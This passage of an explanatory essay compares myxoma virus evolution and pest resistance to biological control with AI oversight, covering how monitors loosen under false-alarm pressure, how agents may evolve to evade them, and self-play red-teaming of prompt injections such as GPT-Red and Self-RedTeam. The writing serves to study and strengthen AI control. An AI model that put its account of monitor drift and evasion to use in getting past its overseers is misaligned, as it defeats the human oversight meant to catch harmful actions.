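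Australian strains also became deadlier, in an unexpected way. *Next step in the ongoing arms race* (2017), from largely the same research group, reports that most viruses collected in the 1990s caused an immune collapse resembling septic shock, which strains from the 1950s had not done. In *Divergent Evolutionary Pathways of Myxoma Virus in Australia* (2022), Kerr, Cattadori and colleagues tested viruses from 2012 to 2015. Of the first five tested, three killed every susceptible rabbit within 13 days, one was only slightly slower, and one was much milder.

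Partway through this work the rabbit supplier changed, and the new laboratory rabbits turned out to be partly resistant, which allowed a direct comparison. A 1993 virus that killed the usual rabbits in about 12 days took more than 16 days to kill the new ones, which moved it from grade 1 to around grade 3A. The trade-off model depends on this effect, that the same virus is less severe in a resistant host.

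The team suggests that the virus evolved to prevent inflammation in the skin, which let it multiply there for longer and spread better. Severe immune collapse may be a side effect. If so, selection for spread brought severity back, just as it had earlier produced mildness. The team also warns that bacteria overrun rabbits infected with the modern strains, so a modern grade 1 is not directly comparable with the grade 1 of 1950.

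The 2012 comparison of 24 complete virus genomes from both continents found 482 mutations, but none that identified a particular grade of virulence, so nobody could have predicted a strain's severity by watching one gene.

Andrew Read, a biologist on the team, told Penn State that the findings show viruses do not always evolve to become milder, and he describes the contest as an arms race. Cooke and colleagues dispute that it is one in the strict sense, where each gain on one side drives the next gain on the other. Rabbit resistance rose in steps, and they attribute the second step to the introduction of fleas. They also note that nobody has measured rabbits' resistance to myxomatosis for almost 30 years. Researchers therefore know how severe recent viruses are in laboratory rabbits, but not in the rabbits they now infect.

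### Why rabbits stayed scarce

Rabbit numbers stayed far below their old level even after milder strains of the virus and resistant rabbits appeared. In the early 1990s they were perhaps 5% of that level in farming country and 25% in the drier rangelands. These are rough estimates, because nobody knew how many rabbits there had been before 1950.

Rabbit numbers were recovering by the 1960s, and people had to intervene again to keep them down. From 1968, Australian researchers released European rabbit fleas, which could spread the virus in winter and spring, before the mosquitoes were active. Cooke (2022) explains in *Fifty-year review* that the disease then reached very young rabbits in cold weather, when they were least likely to survive it. At four sites in South Australia, it killed an estimated 80–90% of the young.

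The fleas kept rabbit numbers down without anyone choosing a deadlier virus. At Belton, where the fleas persisted, rabbits fell from about 2.0 per hectare to 0.2 by 1982 and stayed there for twelve years. At Witchitie, a drier site 32 km away, numbers stayed very low while fleas were abundant, but returned to their former level after the fleas died out in the drought of 1982. In Britain, rabbits also increased greatly on experimental plots where researchers killed the fleas with insecticide.

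Moderately severe myxomatosis accounted for most of the reduction in rabbit numbers, and making the virus deadlier added less than one might expect. In Cooke's rough model, based partly on an experiment at Lake Urana, rabbits number more than eight per hectare without the disease and one or two when the virus kills about half of infected adults. Even when researchers used fleas to spread one of the deadliest strains known, numbers did not fall below about 0.25 per hectare.

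A female rabbit produces about 30 young a year, and the population holds steady if only 2–3% of them survive. When the disease kills many young rabbits early in the season, those born later have more and better food, so more of them survive, which partly offsets the effect of a more severe disease.

The myxoma virus therefore comes fairly close to stable control, though only with the help of the fleas. But since 1995 a second virus, which causes rabbit haemorrhagic disease, has also been killing Australian rabbits, so low rabbit numbers after that date can't be attributed to myxomatosis alone.

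### Pressure on an AI overseer to become lenient

The myxoma virus became milder because its spread depended on the rabbits it harmed. By analogy, an AI overseer may become more lenient if its continued use depends on the people it inconveniences. A team that can switch off its monitor, raise the score needed for an alert or exempt its own project has a reason to do so every time the monitor interrupts harmless work. The team can see these interruptions much more easily than the harm the monitor prevents.

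A hypothetical company illustrates how the trade-off model could apply to AI oversight. Its agents attempt ten harmful actions a month. A strict overseer catches 90% of them, but staff find it so tiresome that managers remove it after three months. A moderate one catches 70% and stays in use for two years. The strict overseer catches 27 harmful actions before its removal, while the moderate one catches 168. The strict one would have to stay in use for nearly 19 months to match that.

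These numbers are invented, and the comparison counts every harmful action equally. If one action in the first three months could destroy the company's records, the strict overseer may well be the better choice. The example also assumes that nothing replaces the strict overseer once it is gone. But it shows why the catch rate at launch is a poor basis for choosing between settings unless the designer also considers how long each is likely to last.

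The evidence that people loosen AI overseers because they raise too many false alarms is so far only indirect. METR chose the false-alarm rate in its tests to suit its researchers' workload, and the testers in Anthropic's study grew more lenient as requests piled up. OpenAI chose to run the evaluation behind the Hugging Face break-in without its cyber classifiers, setting aside a safeguard to get work done, though not because of false alarms.

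Windows Vista, which Microsoft released in 2007, is an older and more complete example. It asked users for permission before many changes to the system, and they complained about the constant prompts. In response, Microsoft made the next version, Windows 7, ask less often by default and gave users a slider to reduce the prompts further. The gatekeeper was not an AI, and fewer prompts may have made people read the remaining ones more carefully.

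Oversight can also become more lenient without anyone changing the main setting, just as the virus could become milder through many different mutations. Staff may add exemptions, route urgent jobs around the overseer, shorten the list of actions it reviews, or close its alerts unread. A manager who checks only the alert threshold would find it unchanged in all four cases. Testing the whole arrangement with planted cases of misbehaviour would be more informative, because it shows which cases are still caught and acted on.

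### Where the parallel fails

The people who set an overseer's thresholds can think ahead. The virus changed through random mutation and selection, which could not preserve a strain with shorter infections just because it left fewer rabbits. A company can decide that protecting patients' records justifies a great deal of annoyance and keep a strict setting for years, and it can also reverse a bad decision in minutes.

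Reversing the loosening may not be enough. Australians kept releasing the virulent virus in the 1950s, but milder strains repeatedly outcompeted it because the conditions that favoured them had not changed. If a company restores a strict setting after an incident but its overseer still blocks as many harmless actions as before, the company should expect the same complaints and will probably loosen the setting again.

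The virus and an overseer also become milder for different reasons. The virus did so because it spread better when its target, the rabbit, lived longer. An overseer mostly does so to spare bystanders, such as a programmer whose harmless command it keeps blocking. The target may still benefit. If a team exempts all deletions in a folder to save its programmers trouble, an agent that deletes the wrong files there is exempt too.

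The most important difference is that an overseer has no built-in mechanism that makes it stricter when agents get better at evading it. When rabbits became resistant, more severe strains of the virus spread better, so natural selection restored some of its severity. But agents that evade an overseer better cause fewer alerts and complaints, so the people running it may feel less need to tighten it.

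Some overseers are also harder to remove, for instance because a contract or a regulator requires them. But a company required to run a monitor can still comply by running a very lenient one, unless the rule specifies what the monitor has to catch.

### Choosing a setting that will last

The experience with fleas suggests that a designer should check how much an overseer covers before making it harsher. If a monitor reviews only 60% of agents' actions and catches 80% of the harmful ones it reviews, it catches 48% of all harmful actions, assuming they are spread evenly. Raising its catch rate to 95% would bring the total to 57%, while extending the existing monitor to all actions would bring it to 80%. Wider coverage also creates more false alarms, but it doesn't make the overseer stricter with the people already subject to it.

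Designers can also vary severity by action. A virus has one level of virulence in a given rabbit, but an overseer can log a doubtful file edit, delay an unusual network connection and block a database deletion until a person approves it. People are more likely to accept an overseer that interrupts them rarely and for an obvious reason.

However severe an overseer is set to be, somebody has to watch for drift. An operator can require every exemption to have a named owner and an expiry date, so that it lapses unless a person renews it. This partly makes up for the overseer's lack of a mechanism like the one that restored the virus's severity. The person who approves a looser threshold should not be the one whose work it speeds up, and should first see how many planted cases the looser version would miss. If misses would rise from 1 in 100 to 3 in 100, the team can weigh that increase against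 having fewer alarms, and may reasonably accept it.

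## Judging whether control will last: resistance in pests

An overseer that stays strict can still fail if its targets become resistant to it. More than 540 species of insects and related animals have evolved resistance to at least one chemical pesticide, according to *Integration of Plant Defense Traits with Biological Control of Arthropod Pests* (2016). Living control agents seem to last much better. Holt and Hochberg (1997) pointed out in *When Is Biological Control Evolutionarily Stable (or Is It)?* that reports of resistance were far rarer in biological control, especially where the control agent was a predator or a parasitoid (an insect, usually a small wasp, whose young develop on or inside another insect and kill it). Resistance to pathogens, as in Australia's rabbits, is less unusual.

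The contrast still holds. McGowan and Boulton (2025), in *Is resistance futile?*, write that researchers have reported resistance to insect control agents only a handful of times.

### Why resistance to living enemies is rare

Some of the difference may come from who is looking. A farmer whose spray fails sees live insects within days, whereas a wasp can lose effectiveness over ten years without anybody counting. People also use chemicals against far more pests. Holt and Hochberg accepted that such biases were possible, but they thought the pattern still needed explaining and offered five biological reasons:

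1. Pests may lack the inherited variation that resistance requires.
2. Genetic constraints may hold resistance back, for example if the genes that protect a pest also make it less fertile.
3. Selection for resistance may be weak even when control is strong.
4. Selection may change direction over time.
5. The control agent may evolve too and cancel the pest's gains.

A lack of variation looks like the least promising of these, at least for the glasshouse whitefly. McGowan and Boulton exposed young whitefly from 35 families to *Encarsia formosa*, a wasp that growers release in greenhouses. About 30% survived, compared with 97% of unexposed whitefly. In five families every exposed insect died, while in others up to 60% lived. The experiment was unbalanced, so their estimate of how much of this variation is inherited is rough, but selection plainly had some variation to act on.

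Whitefly that survived an attack laid about 21 eggs in four days, compared with 37 for unexposed whitefly, and a smaller share of their eggs hatched (16% against 28%). Together these figures imply about a third as many young, but that is still more than the survivors would have had if the wasp had killed them. Reduced reproduction prevents resistance from spreading only if resistant insects also have fewer young when no wasp attacks them, and this experiment did not measure that.

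Holt and Hochberg focus mostly on the third reason, weak selection. Selection for resistance can be weak even when wasps kill enough pests to keep them scarce. Suppose a pest lives both on leaves, where wasps kill nearly all of it, and under bark, where they rarely reach it. Most of the next generation's parents then come from under the bark, where resistance gives an insect almost no advantage. The bark is a refuge, meaning a place, life stage or condition in which the pest escapes its control agent.

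Pea aphids provide field evidence that selection can change direction. Some carry a bacterium, passed from mother to young, that protects them against a parasitoid wasp. In *Self-perpetuating ecological–evolutionary dynamics in an agricultural host–parasite system*, Ives, Barton and colleagues (2020) stocked four large field cages with equal numbers of protected and unprotected aphids. They cut the crop in strips in two cages, so that the wasps always had aphids to attack, and all at once in the other two. After about six aphid generations, 62% of the aphids were protected in the strip-cut cages and 10% in the others.

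The protection also slows the aphids' growth slightly. Ives and colleagues calculated that, with typical numbers of protected aphids in a field, carrying the bacterium benefits an aphid only when wasps parasitise more than about 21% of aphids. Parasitism observed in farmers' fields ranged from 0% to 84%. Every field sample they tested over five years included aphids with protective bacteria, but those aphids never took over permanently.

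Wasps, unlike chemicals, can also evolve. *Prior adaptation of parasitoids improves biological control of symbiont-protected pests* describes laboratory experiments in which wasps became much better at attacking protected aphids after only 4–10 generations. Commercial suppliers may undo this advantage. McGowan and Boulton note that suppliers usually breed wasps on highly susceptible hosts, where the ability to overcome resistance brings no benefit.

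### The Argentine stem weevil

Resistance in New Zealand's Argentine stem weevil seems to have undermined a successful parasitoid across the whole country, which is rare. By the 1980s the weevil was causing NZ$74–251 million of damage to pasture a year. In 1991 researchers introduced the parasitoid, a South American wasp called *Microctonus hyperodae*. In the early years, parasitism peaked at 80–90% of weevils.

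In *Intensified agriculture favors evolved resistance to biological control*, Tomasetto, Tylianakis and colleagues (2017) assembled 21 years of records from 196 sites, based on dissections of about 11,000 weevils, and found that parasitism had fallen by 44%. The decline began seven years (about 14 weevil generations) after the wasp's release and levelled off after twelve years. They estimated the resulting damage at about NZ$160 million a year.

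The timing makes resistance a plausible explanation. Different regions received the wasp in different years between 1991 and 1998, and the decline in each region followed the local release date. A change in the weather or in farming practice would more likely have affected the whole country in the same year. Climate, elevation and the number of wasps released did not explain the decline either. The pattern was not perfectly regular. *Breakdown in classical biological control of Argentine stem weevil* (2018), which used 25 years of data, found a one-year lag between regions.

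Nobody has established how the weevils resist. Researchers have dissected thousands of them and found no sign that they smother the wasp's eggs. The type of grass does matter. In laboratory cages, wasps parasitised about 46% of weevils on perennial ryegrass, which dominates New Zealand's pastures, and about 75% on the less common Italian ryegrass. Tomasetto and colleagues saw the same pattern in field plots. Unpublished tests from the 1990s had found no such difference. These results suggest that the weevils adapted to escape the wasp on the grass where most of them live.

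### Why the wasp fell behind

One suspected cause is a difference in how the two insects reproduce. The weevil reproduces sexually, which creates new combinations of genes in every generation. Female wasps lay unfertilised eggs that develop into clones of their mother. The founding stock was also small, at 132 wasps.

Casanovas, Goldson and Tylianakis (2018), in *Asymmetry in reproduction strategies drives evolution of resistance in biological control systems*, modelled this contest. They gave the weevils an average resistance trait *n* and the wasps a matching attack trait *p*. The share of weevils that resist is

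1 − exp(−(*n* − *p*)²).

About 1% of weevils resist when the gap between *n* and *p* is 0.1, 63% when it is 1, and 89% when it is 1.5. In each generation, selection shifts each average in proportion to that population's additive genetic variance, roughly the inherited variation that selection can use. In the model, a clonal wasp has none, so *p* stays fixed while *n* moves away.

After 300 generations, a wasp that could not evolve parasitised only about 5% of weevils. The wasp prevented resistance altogether only when it had at least three times as much variance as the weevil, and it then parasitised 72% of weevils. Clonal wasps reproduce faster because they produce no males, but this did little to make up for their inability to adapt.

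Casanovas and colleagues tested the model on a second New Zealand pest, the lucerne weevil, whose parasitoid wasp reproduces sexually. Parasitism 3 and 12 years after the wasp's release matched the model's prediction of no decline. This supports the model less than it appears to, because the lucerne weevil has one generation a year, so the test covers only 12 generations, and control of the stem weevil had not begun to fail after that many generations either. The model also predicted a slower loss of control than the stem weevil's records show.

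New Zealand's pastures may have contributed in two further ways. Improved pasture covers about 40% of the country, and much of it consists of one ryegrass and one clover, so the weevils have few refuges. They also have few other enemies. A defence against one enemy may be useless or harmful against another, but a pest that faces only one benefits from the same defence everywhere. All of these conditions occurred together, so we can't tell from this case how much each mattered.

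Goldson, Tomasetto and Popay (2014), in *Biological control against invasive species in simplified ecosystems*, argue that the conditions that produced the early success also favoured resistance. When there are few refuges, wasps can reach nearly every weevil, and selection for resistance is at its strongest. By analogy, if an overseer's verdicts affect which targets persist, its designer should not assume that it will keep catching almost everything because it did so in its first months.

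Adding another wasp would not necessarily have helped. In the model, adding a second clonal wasp left total parasitism at 6%, while adding one that could evolve raised it to at least 50% and drove the original clonal wasp extinct. Both results assume that a single trait protects weevils against both wasps.

### A pest that stayed under control

California red scale, a sap-sucking insect, can number in the millions on a citrus tree and kill it. People introduced about 50 natural enemies against it, and about eight became established. Full control came only after 1959, with the parasitoid wasp *Aphytis melinus*. In the part of southern California where ecologists have studied the scale most, it has since stayed at about 1/200 of the density it reaches without natural enemies.

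The ecologist William Murdoch and colleagues spent 20 years finding out why. *Host Suppression and Stability in a Parasitoid-Host System* (Murdoch, Briggs and Swarbrick, 2005) describes an artificial outbreak. The researchers caged lemon trees and added young scale insects to four of them for about three months. The number of wasps in those cages rose roughly a hundredfold. Two months after the last addition, the density of scale had fallen almost to the level on untreated trees, and it stayed there. A model with parameters taken from other data predicted these changes closely.

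Two features of the insects' lives seem to matter most. Adult female scale are invulnerable to the wasp, so they keep producing young even when wasps are abundant, which prevents the boom and bust that would follow if the wasps killed nearly all the scale. The wasp also develops about three times as fast as the scale, with six generations a year to the scale's two, so it can overtake an outbreak while it is still small. In the model, control failed if the wasp took four times as long to develop, or if the invulnerable stage was a quarter as long.

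These experiments studied the stability of numbers and did not test for resistance. The history still offers some evidence about resistance, because the scale went through about 80 generations in the first 40 years of control, while the stem weevil began to escape its wasp after only 14. *Aphytis melinus* reproduces sexually and has three generations for each of the scale's, which should help it keep up with any resistance the scale evolves. Many of the scale also live where the wasp cannot reach them.

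### Refuges weaken control but can slow resistance

In one Californian grapefruit grove, the bark in the interior of the trees protected scale insects from many of the wasps. *Regulation of an Insect Population Under Biological-Control* (Murdoch, Luck and colleagues, 1995) reports that the scale were about 100 times denser there than on the outside of the trees. This refuge seemed a good explanation for the stable numbers, so the researchers removed the scale living in it. *Refuge dynamics and metapopulation dynamics* (Murdoch, Swarbrick and colleagues, 1996) reports that the population outside stayed stable but became smaller, presumably because fewer young scale were moving out from the bark.

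That fits a wider pattern. In *Refuge Theory and Biological Control* (1993), Hawkins, Thomas and Hochberg compared many biological control projects and found that control was less likely to succeed when refuges protected more of the pest population from parasitoids. If the goal is to have the fewest pests this year, it is therefore better to have few refuges.

Growers of Bt crops nevertheless plant refuges on purpose. Engineers have given these crops a gene from the bacterium *Bacillus thuringiensis*, so the plants make a protein that kills certain insects. A refuge is a nearby area of ordinary plants where susceptible insects survive. *Biological Limits on Agricultural Intensification* (Laxminarayan and Simpson, 2000) describes the American rules of the time, under which farmers typically had to plant a refuge equal to 20% of their Bt crop area if they sprayed the refuge with other pesticides,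 or 4% if they left it unsprayed.

A refuge reduces the share of insects exposed to the toxin and also provides mates for the survivors. *Governing evolution* (2019) explains that this second effect is strongest when resistance is rare and recessive, meaning that an insect needs two copies of the resistance gene to survive. Suppose one caterpillar in a million has two copies. Without a refuge, the few survivors can mate only with one another, and all their young are resistant. If a refuge supplies 500 susceptible moths for every survivor, each survivor will almost certainly mate with one of them. Their young have only one copy each, so the crop kills them.

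Refuges can help even when resistance is not recessive. In northern China, a mutation that protects cotton bollworms even if they carry only one copy became 100 times more common between 2006 and 2016, according to *Refuges of conventional host plants counter dominant resistance of cotton bollworm* (2023). It then spread no further through at least 2020, as farmers grew more of the other crops that bollworms eat. Simulations indicated that the larger refuge these crops provided was enough to explain the halt. The evidence comes from 15 years of real farming, not a controlled experiment.

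The pink bollworm, another cotton pest, remained susceptible for years in Arizona, where most growers planted refuges, but became resistant in India, where few did. The two places differ in many other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive.

Refuges mostly delay resistance rather than prevent it. Documented cases in which resistance reduced a Bt crop's usefulness in the field rose from 3 in 2005 to 26 in 2020. American farmers began growing Bt maize against the western corn rootworm in 2003, and resistant rootworms appeared within eight years despite the refuge policy. *Field-Evolved Resistance to Bt Maize by Western Corn Rootworm* (2011) notes that refuges delay resistance less when the resistance is less recessive.

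### How fast resistance spreads

A short calculation shows what a refuge can achieve. Suppose a share *e* of pests meets the control agent, which kills a share *k* of the susceptible pests it meets and none of the resistant ones. Resistance reduces fitness by a share *c*, whether or not the agent is present. Susceptible pests then keep 1 − *ek* of their normal fitness and resistant ones keep 1 − *c*, so each generation multiplies the ratio of resistant to susceptible pests by

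(1 − *c*) / (1 − *ek*).

Resistance spreads only if the share of susceptible pests that the agent kills (*ek*) is greater than the share of fitness lost to resistance (*c*).

Suppose resistance lowers a pest's fitness by 10%, 80% of pests are exposed, and exposure kills 90% of susceptible pests. Susceptible pests then keep 1 − 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.28 of their fitness and resistant pests keep 0.9, so the ratio of resistant to susceptible pests is multiplied by 3.21 each generation. If 1 pest in 10,000 is resistant at first, half will be resistant after about 8 generations, by the logarithm rule from the caterpillar example. The table uses the 90% death rate throughout.

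| Pests exposed | Cost of resistance | Susceptible pests killed | Growth of the ratio per generation | Generations until half are resistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 10% | 72% | 3.21 | 8 |
| 80% | 40% | 72% | 2.14 | 12 |
| 40% | 10% | 36% | 1.41 | 27 |
| 20% | 10% | 18% | 1.10 | 99 |
| 10% | 10% | 9% | 0.99 | Resistance does not spread |
| 40% | 40% | 36% | 0.94 | Resistance does not spread |

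Halving exposure from 80% to 40% keeps the agent effective more than three times as long, but it also halves the share of pests killed. If each survivor leaves two young, the pest population initially shrinks by 44% a generation at 80% exposure and grows by 28% at 40%. A refuge large enough to cut exposure to 40% would therefore slow resistance without controlling the pest.

At 40% exposure, raising the fitness penalty of resistance from 10% to 40% stops resistance from spreading without letting more susceptible pests survive. The starting share of resistant pests matters little. With 80% exposure and a 10% penalty, starting from 1 in a million instead of 1 in 10,000 delays resistance by only about four generations.

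The calculation assumes that resistant parents have only resistant young. If resistance is recessive and pests mate at random, the figure in the first row of the table rises from 8 generations to a little over 50, and the figure in the third row rises from 27 to about 260. We should not expect a similar delay with AI, because an attacker can copy a working method whole, without diluting it through mating. The table's original figures are therefore the better guide for AI.

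### What to check in an overseer

A pest that escapes the wasp also escapes selection by it, so in biology a refuge always gives up some control. Developers can often avoid this tradeoff by blocking harmful actions but keeping the verdicts out of training. They cannot do this with outside attackers, and letting attacks through just to keep the attackers' methods out of date would be foolish. They can limit the number of attempts an attacker gets and how much each refusal explains, although explanations also help agents that make honest mistakes.

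Wherever an overseer does select among its targets, the biological cases suggest five things to check:

1. How much evasion costs the target. Testers can compare a red-team agent that evades the overseer with one that makes no attempt to. If the evasive agent completes its task 95% as often, evasion costs about 5%. An overseer that stops 36% of the other agent's attempts would then favour evasion strongly.
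2. How many of the overseer's verdicts affect which targets persist. Wider coverage improves control, but it also increases selection if developers train on the results.
3. How often each side changes in response to the other. A developer can count the updates that used newly discovered misses and compare them with the number of new attack methods over the same period. Updates that only make the overseer cheaper or faster do not count, just as the clonal wasp's quick reproduction did not help it adapt.
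4. Whether a way past the overseer already exists. Before release, people can read a sample of the runs that the overseer passed, concentrating on tasks that tempt agents to misbehave. Even a very rare success matters, because rarity delays its spread by only a few generations.
5. How many generations of targets the overseer has faced, counted in model releases or attackers' retries instead of months. The stem weevil's wasp performed well for seven years, which was only 14 weevil generations.

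An overseer does not always have to last. In Laxminarayan and Simpson's model, preserving as much of a pesticide's effectiveness as possible is usually not the best economic choice, and the prospect of better pesticides makes it even less worthwhile. They also warn that pests resistant to one chemical may already resist its replacement. A team that expects to replace its overseer within months can worry less about resistance, provided it has tested the replacement against the methods that get past the current one.

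## Training AI attackers and defenders against each other

In self-play, an attacker and a defender train against each other at the same time. Unlike wasps that suppliers breed on susceptible hosts, a red-team agent trained this way faces a defender that keeps improving. The developer hopes to find and fix weaknesses before an outside attacker finds them.

In the main experiments on language models, the defender is an agent or chatbot that has to resist attacks itself. A developer could also train a monitor this way, with the attacker trying to get harmful actions past it. Most of the lessons should carry over, although that is an inference. The developer would have to keep the attacker separate from any deployed agent, because an agent trained to get past a monitor may keep doing so once deployed.

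### The game and its equilibrium

Self-play is a two-player game. In the simplest version, a judge scores each exchange, and the attacker gains exactly what the defender loses. The game is at equilibrium when neither player can do better by changing only its own strategy.

Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) prove in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* that if their training game reaches equilibrium, the defending chatbot must answer every prompt safely. The defender scores −1 for an unsafe answer, zero or more for a safe one, and zero for a plain refusal. If one prompt still drew an unsafe answer, the attacker could send it every time and keep the defender's score at −1. The defender could then raise its score to zero by refusing everything, so the game would not be at equilibrium.

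The proof does not show that training will reach an equilibrium, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge. It also counts an answer as safe if the judge rates it safe, even when the judge has been fooled. A defender that refused everything would satisfy the theorem, so a practical version of the game has to penalise refusals of harmless requests.

In some games, many attacks still succeed at equilibrium. Suppose an attacker has two methods and the defender can guard against only one at a time. An attack succeeds if the defender is guarding against the other method. At equilibrium, both sides choose between the methods at random with equal odds, and half of all attacks succeed. More training cannot lower that rate unless the defender learns to guard against both methods at once.

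### Why training can go round in circles

If each side in this example responds only to the other's latest choice, the two never settle. The defender guards against A, so the attacker switches to B. The defender then guards against B, and the attacker goes back to A. Each change helps the side that makes it, but neither side gets better overall.

Gradual learning has the same problem. Let *x* be how far the attacker's use of method A is above one half, and *y* how far the defender's guarding against A is above one half. The share of attacks that succeed is then ½ − 2*xy*. The defender wants the product *xy* to be high, the attacker wants it to be low, and the equilibrium is at *x* = *y* = 0. With *xy* as the score, suppose both sides adjust simultaneously, each by a step of size 0.1 in the direction that helps it:

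new *x* = *x* − 0.1*y*

new *y* = *y* + 0.1*x*

Squaring both lines and adding them gives 1.01(*x*² + *y*²), because the cross terms cancel. Each step therefore multiplies the distance from equilibrium by √1.01, and 100 steps multiply it by 1.01⁵⁰, or about 1.64. The players spiral outwards, circling the equilibrium roughly once every 63 steps.

For example, suppose the attacker starts by using A 60% of the time while the defender guards against each method equally often. After 100 steps, the attacker uses A about 36% of the time and the defender guards against it about 42% of the time, so they are further from equilibrium than when they started. Smaller steps slow this drift. Over 1,000 steps of 0.01, their distance from equilibrium grows by only about 5%, but they still circle it. If they take turns instead of moving at the same time, they stop drifting away but keep circling.

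Averaging helps because the players' strategies spiral around the equilibrium, so errors in opposite directions largely cancel. Over those 100 steps, the attacker uses A 49% of the time on average and the defender guards against it 52% of the time, both much closer to one half than their final values. A defender that picked one of its past versions at random for each attack would therefore do better than its latest version. If the spiral grows for long enough, the averages also drift.

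Developers rarely want to deploy a random mixture of old models, so they usually train each new version against many opponents. An attacker that faces only the latest defender gains by returning to an old method once that defender no longer blocks it. If the attacker also has to beat earlier defenders that still block the old method, it gains more from finding a method that works against all of them.

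### Programs that fight in a simulated computer

In *Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026), researchers at MIT and the Japanese company Sakana AI measured this effect in Core War, a programming game from 1984. Programs called warriors share the memory of a simulated computer, and each is written to crash the others and be the last one running. The researchers used a small language model, GPT-4.1 mini, to write and modify warriors. In each round, their system evolved a new warrior to beat the winners of earlier rounds, which stayed unchanged. They ran the process from 96 different human-written warriors.

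To measure cycling, the team counted sets of three warriors in which each beat one of the others, as in rock-paper-scissors. Training against up to ten previous winners, instead of only the latest one, reduced the number of these cycles by 77%.

The warriors also became more general. Over the rounds, they beat or tied a growing share of 317 human-written warriors that they had not trained against. This happened even when each warrior trained against only the previous winner, so a long history of opponents was not necessary for improvement, although it reduced cycling.

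Training against a fixed opponent gave much narrower results. The system evolved one specialist against each of 294 human warriors. Together the specialists could beat or tie 96.3% of the human warriors, but the average specialist could beat or tie only 27.9%. The lower figure is more relevant to an overseer, which usually has to face every attack with the same model.

Warriors from separate runs came to perform more alike against human opponents, but their code stayed as varied as before. This convergence was weak and visible only across many runs, and a curve fitted to the results implies that complete convergence would take an exponential number of rounds. By analogy, two companies that train overseers in similar ways could produce overseers that miss the same attacks, even if their internals are quite different.

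Core War is much simpler than AI oversight. Both sides are the same kind of program, nobody can dispute who won, and there are no bystanders whose work a warrior might disrupt.

### How OpenAI trained GPT-Red

GPT-Red, which OpenAI announced in July 2026, is a far larger test of self-play. OpenAI trained it mainly to find prompt injections (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026, *GPT-Red*). In a prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in something an AI agent will read, such as a web page or an email, to make the agent do something its user did not ask for, or writes directly to the model to try to override its developer's instructions. OpenAI keeps GPT-Red in-house, and Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI built GPT-Red to hack its own AI, and hid it*, reports that it works too well to release.

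A training round runs as follows:

1. The system picks a task, such as searching the web or editing code, and a defender to carry it out.
2. It chooses a place where a realistic attacker could insert something, and gives GPT-Red a goal, such as making the defender leak simulated private data.
3. GPT-Red drafts attacks, tries them on the defender, studies the responses and submits a final version.
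4. Automatic checks and AI judges reject attacks that break the rules, for example by changing something a real attacker could not reach. A rejected attack earns nothing.
5. The system inserts the final attack and lets the defender continue its task.
6. GPT-Red earns a reward if the attack achieved its goal. The defender earns one for resisting the attack and completing the user's task.
7. Reinforcement learning updates both models.

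The defender's reward depends on finishing the task because an agent could otherwise resist every injection by ignoring all web pages and emails. The attacker's and defender's rewards are not exact opposites, since neither side succeeds if the defender ignores the attack but fails the task. Liu and colleagues' theorem does not strictly apply to a game like this, although a defender that always resists and finishes its task would still be the ideal outcome.

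GPT-Red started from GPT-5.5, OpenAI's best model at the time. Its training used about as much computing power as the reinforcement learning behind a recent GPT-5 model, which made it the largest published run of its kind devoted to safety. The training also included ordinary tasks so that GPT-Red would stay good at following instructions and using tools.

### What happened as the defenders improved

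In smaller, controlled experiments, Wallace and colleagues paired an attacker that would not refuse harmful requests with a smaller defender from the GPT-5 series. The attack success rate rose when the attacker found a new strategy, fell when the defender learned to resist it, and rose again when the attacker switched to another. Simple attacks appeared early in training, and some of the strongest and most complex emerged only later.

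Pure cycling, as in the *xy* game, could produce this rise and fall but not the overall improvement on both sides. The defender's resistance to attacks held out of training rose almost steadily throughout, and later attackers were generally better than early ones, even against old defenders. Defenders that trained against a fixed attacker improved more slowly and ended up less robust, even when that attacker could refine its attacks by trying them out first.

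In preliminary runs, self-play with a single defender often failed in a different way, with the attacker coming to use only a narrow class of strategies. Attackers trained against a defender that did not learn also tended to do this, and they did worse against unfamiliar defenders. An attacker with one opponent needs only one method that works, much as the Argentine stem weevil, with one main enemy, needed only one defence.

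Adding more defenders helped, especially when they were strong against different kinds of attack. In one experiment, the team trained an early version of GPT-Red against nine frozen defenders, then tried the attacks that beat each defender on the other eight. The attacks did not always transfer, which suggests that the attacker had learned to target each model's particular weaknesses. A developer therefore cannot safely assume that attacks collected from one model will test another equally well.

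### How well GPT-5.6 resisted attack

OpenAI then used GPT-Red to generate attacks to train GPT-5.6. For one test, the team ranked GPT-Red's attacks by success rate, trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and held out the stronger half. It also held out some datasets and the whole area of agentic coding.

| Test | Result for GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|
| GPT-Red attacks the model in scenarios from a public 2025 prompt-injection competition | Under 4% of attacks succeed |
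| Strong attacks, datasets and task areas held out of training | Resists more than 50%, and up to 89% on the best result |
| Attacks that people wrote for the 2025 competition | Resists all of them, after correction of one grading error |
| One hard class of direct attacks | Resists 95.9%, compared with 5.2% for GPT-5.1 |

The figure of under 4% may overstate the danger because the exercise left out the other safeguards that surround a deployed model. But GPT-5.6 had already trained against GPT-Red, so it had encountered the attacker's general style even though the scenarios were new. A different attacker might succeed more often. Attackers can also retry, and ten independent attempts at a 4% success rate would give about a one in three chance of at least one success.

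GPT-5.6's perfect result against human attacks is weaker evidence than it looks, because people wrote those attacks for a competition involving older models and couldn't adapt them after seeing GPT-5.6 resist them. But a substantial share of attacks still succeeded on the hardest of the held-out tests. Some of the apparent failures come from ambiguous tasks or grading errors, so even a perfect model might not reach 100%.

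Wallace and colleagues say that robustness "remains far from solved". GPT-Red has had less training on attacks that use images or unfold over several messages, and on jailbreaks, which try to make a model give help that its safety rules forbid. The prompt injection results therefore don't show how well GPT-5.6 resists other kinds of attack.

### Self-play on a smaller budget

Liu and colleagues' system, Self-RedTeam, uses one model as both attacker and defender. As the attacker, the model rewrites a harmful or harmless request to make it harder to handle. As the defender, it answers the rewritten request without seeing the attacker's private reasoning. A separate classifier judges the exchange. The attacker wins if the defender gives a harmful answer or refuses a harmless request. Each experiment took about two to four hours on four graphics processors, which a university group can afford.

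The team compared self-play with training the same defender on a fixed set of prompts. The table gives the results for Qwen2.5-14B, the largest model they tested. Both versions also trained on ordinary conversations to preserve the model's general abilities.

| Measure | Before training | Fixed prompts | Self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success, WildJailbreak | 74.2% | 50.5% | 37.2% |
| Attack success, WildGuardTest | 16.9% | 12.2% | 8.0% |
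| Attack success, HarmBench | 13.1% | 8.4% | 6.4% |
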